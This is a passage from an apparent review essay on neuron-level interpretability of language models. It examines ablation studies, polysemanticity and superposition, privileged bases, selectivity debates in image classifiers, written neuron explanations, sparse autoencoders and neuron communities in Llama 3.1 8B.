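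The control rules out chance, but the method less clearly separates culture from language. The German texts are written in German, so a neuron that responds to the language will tend to count as specific to the culture. Subtracting the language neurons removes only those in the lowest 1% by entropy on Wikipedia. A neuron just outside that limit, or one that responds to German conversation rather than encyclopedia articles, would still count as purely cultural. Texts about German life written in English, or texts from Germany and Switzerland in the same language, would better test whether the neurons respond to culture.

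Namazifard and Galke name their reliance on perplexity as a limitation, and it is a serious one for translation. Suppose a model gives the correct word a probability of 0.8 at each position in a 20-word sentence, so its perplexity is 1.25. If an ablation lowers each of these probabilities to 0.4 but the correct word remains the likeliest at each position, perplexity doubles to 2.5. A model that always picks the likeliest word still writes the same sentence. If the ablation instead lowers only the probability of "not", from 0.8 to 0.01, perplexity rises to just 1.56, but the translation now means the opposite.

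Perplexity is also a poor measure of whether a model will write in the right language. To compute perplexity on a Spanish text, researchers have the model predict each word from the correct Spanish words before it, which make it likely to continue in Spanish. When the model starts a translation, it has no Spanish words to continue from. An ablation could therefore make it begin with a Portuguese word and continue in Portuguese, yet barely change its perplexity on Spanish text.

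## What a single neuron can and cannot explain

Ranking, ablating or setting single neurons makes sense only if a neuron is a natural unit of the model's computation. The information may instead lie in combinations of neurons, which would make each neuron an arbitrary component of a vector. A neuron could then matter a great deal to the output without having a specific function of its own.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue for using neurons as the unit of analysis in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. Neurons are parts of the model itself, whereas the main alternatives come from a second network that researchers train to describe the model, and that description is never complete. The non-linear function in a feed-forward layer also acts on each neuron separately, which favors keeping different information in different neurons.

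Changing a single neuron can also control a model's output predictably. Bau and colleagues, for example, changed the tense of translated verbs by setting one neuron's activation. Arora and colleagues found a neuron in layer 23 of Llama 3.1 8B that helps the model name state capitals. They asked 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and multiplied the neuron's activation by factors between 0 and 2. For most questions, this scaling could switch the model's top answer from the capital (Austin) to the state (Texas).

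One argument against explaining a model through single neurons is that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. No single label fits such a neuron, and ablating it disrupts how the model handles everything the neuron responds to.

### Two features in two neurons

Suppose a layer stores two features of a verb. Tense $f_1$ is 1 for past and −1 for present, and number $f_2$ is 1 for plural and −1 for singular. The layer could give each feature its own neuron, but it could also store them as

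$$n_1 = \frac{f_1 + f_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad n_2 = \frac{f_1 - f_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

No information is lost, because the next layer can recover tense as $(n_1 + n_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and number as $(n_1 - n_2)/\sqrt{2}$. Geometrically, the layer has only rotated the axes (and flipped one of them). But setting $n_1$ to zero leaves $(f_1 - f_2)/2$ where the model reads tense, and $(f_2 - f_1)/2$ where it reads number:

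| Verb | Tense, number | $n_1$ | $n_2$ | Tense, number after zeroing $n_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| were | 1, 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| was | 1, −1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1, −1 |
| are | −1, 1 | 0 | −1.41 | −1, 1 |
| is | −1, −1 | −1.41 | 0 | 0, 0 |

The ablation erases both features from "were" and "is" and changes nothing for "was" and "are". Averaged over many verbs, the neuron appears to matter somewhat for tense and somewhat for number, but neither conclusion describes how the layer works. Removing tense alone requires subtracting $f_1/\sqrt{2}$ from both neurons. Storing features across neurons in this way could explain why removing five SVCCA directions hurt translation about as much as zeroing fifty neurons.

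The other cause is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons. Two neurons can't give three features an axis each, but they can represent them as three directions 120 degrees apart:

$$v_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad v_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad v_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,-\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the two activations by the entries of that feature's direction, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. When only feature 1 is present, the totals are 1, −½ and −½, so the layer correctly reads 1, 0 and 0. When features 1 and 2 are both present, it reads only ½ for each, and when all three are present, they cancel out and it reads 0 for each. The arrangement works well as long as the features rarely occur together. No choice of axes can separate the three features, unlike in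 the rotated case. Zeroing the first neuron erases feature 1 and weakens the other two by a quarter. Zeroing the second leaves feature 1 intact but makes features 2 and 3 indistinguishable.

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) names superposition as a reason explanations of single neurons can fail. A translation model needs superposition because a language requires far more distinctions than a layer has neurons, and superposition is possible because most of those distinctions are irrelevant to any given word.

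### Where a model has preferred axes

The verb example assumes that later layers only take weighted sums of the two neurons. The weights in those layers can then compensate for any rotation of the axes, so the output stays the same and training does not favor aligning a feature with a single neuron.

When a function acts on each neuron separately, rotating the layer's values first can change the result. If two neurons have the values 1 and −1, applying $\max(0, \cdot)$ to each gives 1 and 0. If the layer instead holds these values rotated to 0 and 1.41, the function leaves them unchanged, and rotating back gives 1 and −1. Because the result depends on the axes, researchers call them a privileged basis.

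Feed-forward hidden units have a privileged basis for this reason. So do LSTM neurons, because the gates and the $\tanh$ function act on one neuron at a time. But a privileged basis only favors the use of separate neurons, without guaranteeing it. If an LSTM's gates had similar values for all neurons and the activations stayed small enough for $\tanh$ to be nearly linear, rotating the axes would change little.

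By contrast, little in the arithmetic favours one set of axes for the vector that passes from one Transformer layer to the next, because apart from normalization steps, each layer takes weighted sums of the vector's entries and adds its output to the vector. The "neurons" that Durrani and colleagues and Antverg and Belinkov ranked in BERT and similar models are entries of this vector. Bolukbasi and colleagues also studied such entries and found clear patterns as often for random directions as for neurons, as one would expect if the axes were arbitrary.

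Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units that reproduces Llama's choice between singular and plural verbs. They needed about 100 times as many units when they used entries of the feed-forward layers' output vectors as when they used the hidden units. They hypothesize that the privileged basis explains this difference. The comparison is good evidence that we can learn little about feed-forward neurons from results about "neurons" in output vectors.

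### The dispute over selective units

Researchers who study image classifiers have argued about a closely related question, whether units that respond to one recognizable thing are also the ones that the network needs. Morcos and colleagues, in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how selective each unit is for one class of image:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

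Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 on dogs and 0.1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. They then ablated units one at a time and measured the change in the network's loss.

Selectivity predicted the damage poorly. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the two was 0.095. In a network that classifies CIFAR-10 images, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Morcos and colleagues concluded that a network may not need selective units to perform well. Their index gives a low score to a unit with a little information about every class, but they got similar results with a measure without this weakness. They also noted that they had tested selectivity for whole classes, not for simpler features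 such as shapes.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy hides the damage. Their network recognizes 365 kinds of places, and one of its units responds to beds. Ablating that unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms. Each class counts for only 1/365 of overall accuracy, so these two losses together lower it by just 0.1 points. For more than half of the units in the same layer, ablating the unit lowered accuracy by over 10 points for at least one class.

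With only 200 test images per class, the largest of 365 losses will often look substantial by chance. As a control, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's axes at random, ablated the resulting directions, and rotated back. The largest loss for any class was smaller than with real units, so the network does make some use of its own axes. They also trained a classifier to predict which class ablating a unit would hurt most, given the unit's selectivity for each class. It was right for 38% of units in networks it was not trained on, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing.

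Zhou and colleagues say the two results are compatible. They confirmed that selectivity doesn't predict the loss in overall accuracy, but found that it does predict the largest loss for a single class. BLEU, like overall accuracy, can change little even when performance drops sharply on one category.

Later studies looked beyond single ablations. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) warns that ablations can mislead because units are redundant, and that they can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes experiments in which Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on selectivity. The networks didn't need selective units, and learning them sometimes made performance worse. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) qualifies this result, reporting that selectivity matters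 for learning during the first passes through the training data.

A network that can do without selective units may still use them when it has them, so the training experiments don't contradict the bed unit finding. But they mean that finding such a unit in one model is weak evidence that another model has one. Zhou and colleagues also found that adding dropout to a layer greatly reduced the harm from ablating any one of its units, while units in the layer below became more important.

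### Labels that depend on the text

A neuron can matter even if people describe it wrongly. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the apparent meaning of BERT's neurons changed with the text collection, and they traced this partly to the collections themselves. BERT places sentences from different collections in regions so separate that a simple classifier could tell the collections apart with high accuracy, so the most active sentences from each collection come from different regions. The annotators also contributed to the effect, since some found a pattern in about 90% of the lists they checked and others in fewer than 60%.

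They sorted the sentences of each collection into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily across the groups. Within a single collection, it did for 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It did so in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs. That is still far more than chance would produce, which suggests that some neurons have a stable meaning, but a relationship seen in one collection usually didn't hold in all the others.

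*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that two choices reduce the risk of this illusion. It studies only neurons that promote one particular next word, since their role should depend less on the topic, and it uses a corpus that mixes many sources. Each list of top examples came from at least two of them. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations only in one kind of text. The LSTM translation studies on UN documents have neither safeguard.

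### Testing written explanations

Written explanations allow stricter tests of a neuron's label. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, examined explanations GPT-4 had written for about 300,000 feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 from the top 0.6% by GPT-4's score. For each explanation, they collected sentences with words that fit it and other sentences that activated the neuron.

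On average, a neuron was active for 64% of the words that fit its explanation, and only 50% of the words that activated it fit the explanation. The combined $F_1$ was 0.56, compared with zero for explanations paired with random neurons. One neuron explained as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". The explanations are therefore informative but unreliable for individual words.

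GPT-4's scores didn't reveal these errors because each score was based on only ten examples, five of them among those that activated the neuron most strongly. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". If "2001" doesn't appear in the ten examples, the explanation can get a perfect score even though it is wrong about one of the two years.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the neurons as the explanations describe. They ran the model on "The year after 2000 is" and copied the values of neurons that supposedly represent years into a run on "The year after 2023 is". If the explanation is right about what the neurons do, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. They ran similar tests for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, selecting more neurons each time by their explanation scores.

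In most tasks, changing neurons chosen by their written explanations altered the answer no more often than changing random ones. Neurons for numbers did somewhat better. Redundancy can't fully explain the failure, because neurons chosen by how well their activations matched the right words had much larger effects. In the first layer, the best 20% of these produced about 80% of the whole layer's effect. So effective neurons existed, but the written explanations were poor at identifying them. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing one neuron was enough.

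The capital neuron in Llama is such a case, though Arora and colleagues chose it by its influence on the task and then looked up its description. Their descriptions came from a newer system that writes 20 candidates per neuron and keeps the one that best helps another model predict the neuron's activations. On the Dallas question, they found 257 influential neurons, selected 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted them into six groups with labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five groups altered the answer in the way their labels suggested. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.

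This result is better than the one Huang and colleagues obtained, but the test was easier because the researchers kept only neurons whose descriptions made sense for the task and could choose any multiplier from −4 to 4 for each group.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, which researchers also use for steering, describe a layer by learned directions instead of neurons. These directions, or features, far outnumber the entries of the layer's vector, by eight to one in the versions that Arora and colleagues used. From a vector $x$, a sparse autoencoder computes the strength of every feature:

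$$f = \max\bigl(0,\; W(x - b) + c\bigr)$$

It then rebuilds the vector as $\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i v_i$, where each direction $v_i$ has length 1. A common way to train it is to minimize

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The second term makes it expensive to use many features at once, so most strengths end up at zero.

This penalty can undo the rotation in the verb example. Suppose a word carries only past tense, so $f_1 = 1$ and $f_2 = 0$. Both neurons then have the value 0.71. Describing them with one feature per neuron takes a total strength of 1.41, whereas one feature for the past-tense direction takes only 1. If most words are like this, training will favour the tense direction.

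Verbs usually carry tense and number together. For "were", separate features for past and plural need a total strength of 2, while one feature that stands for "were" needs 1.41. The same is true of "was", "are" and "is". The description of these four verbs with the lowest total strength therefore has one feature per word form, even though the layer stores tense and number. A sparse autoencoder learns which features occur together in the training text, which may not match how the model uses them.

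Arora and colleagues cite related faults in real autoencoders. In feature splitting, several narrow features replace a general one. In feature absorption, a general feature stays inactive where a more specific one has taken over its role. A "plural" feature might be inactive on "parties" because the feature for that word already includes plurality, and removing the "plural" feature would then leave "parties" plural. The rebuilt vector also differs from the original, and the model may depend on the difference. Marks and colleagues (2025), who built the benchmark that Arora and colleagues use, treat this difference as a separate unit when it is influential enough, acknowledging that the features don't capture everything.

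The best argument for the method is that it has found useful features, such as those Brinkmann and colleagues used to change tense and number in translations. However, Arora and colleagues cite Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), among others, for the finding that methods trained on labelled examples often do better.

Arora and colleagues compared neurons and features directly on four types of English sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars" followed by "have" or "has". They measured how strongly the model prefers the correct verb, as a difference $m$ between its scores for the two forms. They kept a small set of units $C$, set all others to their means, and computed

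$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{model}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(\varnothing)$ is the preference with every unit at its mean. If the intact model prefers the correct verb by 4 points, the fully ablated model by 0 and the reduced one by 3.6, faithfulness is 0.9. Completeness uses the same formula but ablates $C$ and keeps everything else. A perfect set has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, which would mean that no backup outside the set can take over.

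About 200 feed-forward neurons, counted once for each word position where they matter, came close to both ideals and roughly matched the features of sparse autoencoders. This result depends on how the units are scored. With integrated gradients, the neuron sets had to be somewhat larger than the feature sets. The difference disappeared with RelP, a score that treats the non-linear parts of the model as fixed multipliers when computing gradients. RelP needs one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in this study.

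The comparison weakens the usual argument for sparse autoencoders, which is that neurons are too entangled to give small explanations. But it covers only one grammatical choice in English, which models make so often that they may have neurons dedicated to it. Arora and colleagues also concede that a reasonably complete set of neurons is still too large for people to interpret easily, and that the neurons need grouping and better descriptions.

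### Small groups of neurons

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, search for such groups without choosing a task first. They work with the feed-forward neurons of Llama 3.1 8B:

1. Run the model on 10 million pieces of text. For each, compute the Taylor score of every neuron for the model's most likely next word, and note the top five neurons in each layer.
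2. Link two neurons if they appear together in these lists much more often than their individual frequencies would predict.
3. Use a clustering algorithm to find tightly linked groups, called communities, of up to 128 neurons. Set aside 17 "always on" neurons that are important for almost any text.
4. Test each community on new text by ablation.

The tests compare the model's probabilities for the next word before and after an ablation, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

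$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_w p(w) \log \frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

The divergence is zero if an ablation leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. If the intact model gives two words probabilities of 90% and 10%, an ablation that changes these to 50% and 50% produces a divergence of 0.37, and one that changes them to 30% and 70% produces a divergence of 0.79.

A community is necessary for a prediction if zeroing it gives a divergence of at least 0.7. It is sufficient if zeroing all the other feed-forward neurons in the same layers, except the always-on ones, gives a divergence of at most 0.2. The second test would be meaningless if those layers didn't affect the prediction, so zeroing the community along with those other neurons must also give a divergence of at least 0.7.

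One community of nine neurons, spread over the first seven layers, detects the plural ending -s. After "Finally, some NGOs", the intact model's top prediction is "are". Without the nine neurons, the top prediction is "leaders", with a probability of 53%, as if the text had been "some NGO". So in this model, even detecting a simple plural ending depends on several neurons working together.

Another community, of six neurons in six layers, promotes words that start with a vowel after "an". On a random sample of texts ending in "an", zeroing the six gave a median divergence of 4.99, while zeroing six random neurons changed most predictions very little. Zeroing all of the 86,016 neurons in those layers except the six and four always-on neurons gave a median of 0.053. Keeping only the always-on neurons gave 3.15, less than zeroing the six alone. Perhaps some of the other neurons promote the wrong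 words once the six no longer outweigh them.

The six neurons also show why testing neurons one by one can fail. Shilov and colleagues kept different combinations of them and zeroed all the other neurons in the six layers except the always-on ones. One neuron in layer 14 recovered most of the prediction by itself, but removing any single neuron from the full group, including that one, made almost no difference. A ranking by single ablations would have placed all six near the bottom. In a less redundant community, which copies a name from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

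Communities passed all the tests in at least one layer for 10.3% of new texts, in at least four layers for 8.7%, and in at least twelve for 3.3%. Some could pass by chance, because the method tries many communities and combinations of layers on each text. To check this, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities within each layer, keeping the size of each community. In a smaller run, the real communities covered 9.9% of texts and the shuffled ones 2.9%. The real communities are clearly better than chance, but the tests are lenient enough for random groups to reach almost a third of their coverage.

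For about 90% of texts, the method found no group that passed. Shilov and colleagues caution that this doesn't rule out small groups for those texts, because gradient scores can miss neurons, rare behaviours provide too few examples, and the clustering lets each neuron belong to only one community at a time. They also note that frequent behaviours are easier to find. A language model labelled 42% of the communities it was shown as completing common phrases such as "each other". Only 3% of the labelled communities concern grammar, but they account for 15% of the texts that the labelled communities cover. The researchers treat these labels as illustrations and cite Huang and colleagues on how such explanations fail.

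A community of neurons may not always be the right unit of explanation either. Some communities may consist of neurons that do different steps of a computation, while others may contain neurons that all push the model's vector in one or two shared directions. In the second case, those directions would explain more than a list of the neurons.

The texts included 29,000 places where the language switches, some from paired sentences of the European Parliament, but the examples that Shilov and colleagues discuss in detail come from English, code and arithmetic. They also score and ablate neurons only at the last word before the prediction. When a model translates "The committee published its report" and is about to write "publicó", the neurons that detected the singular subject may have acted several words earlier, at positions these tests don't cover.
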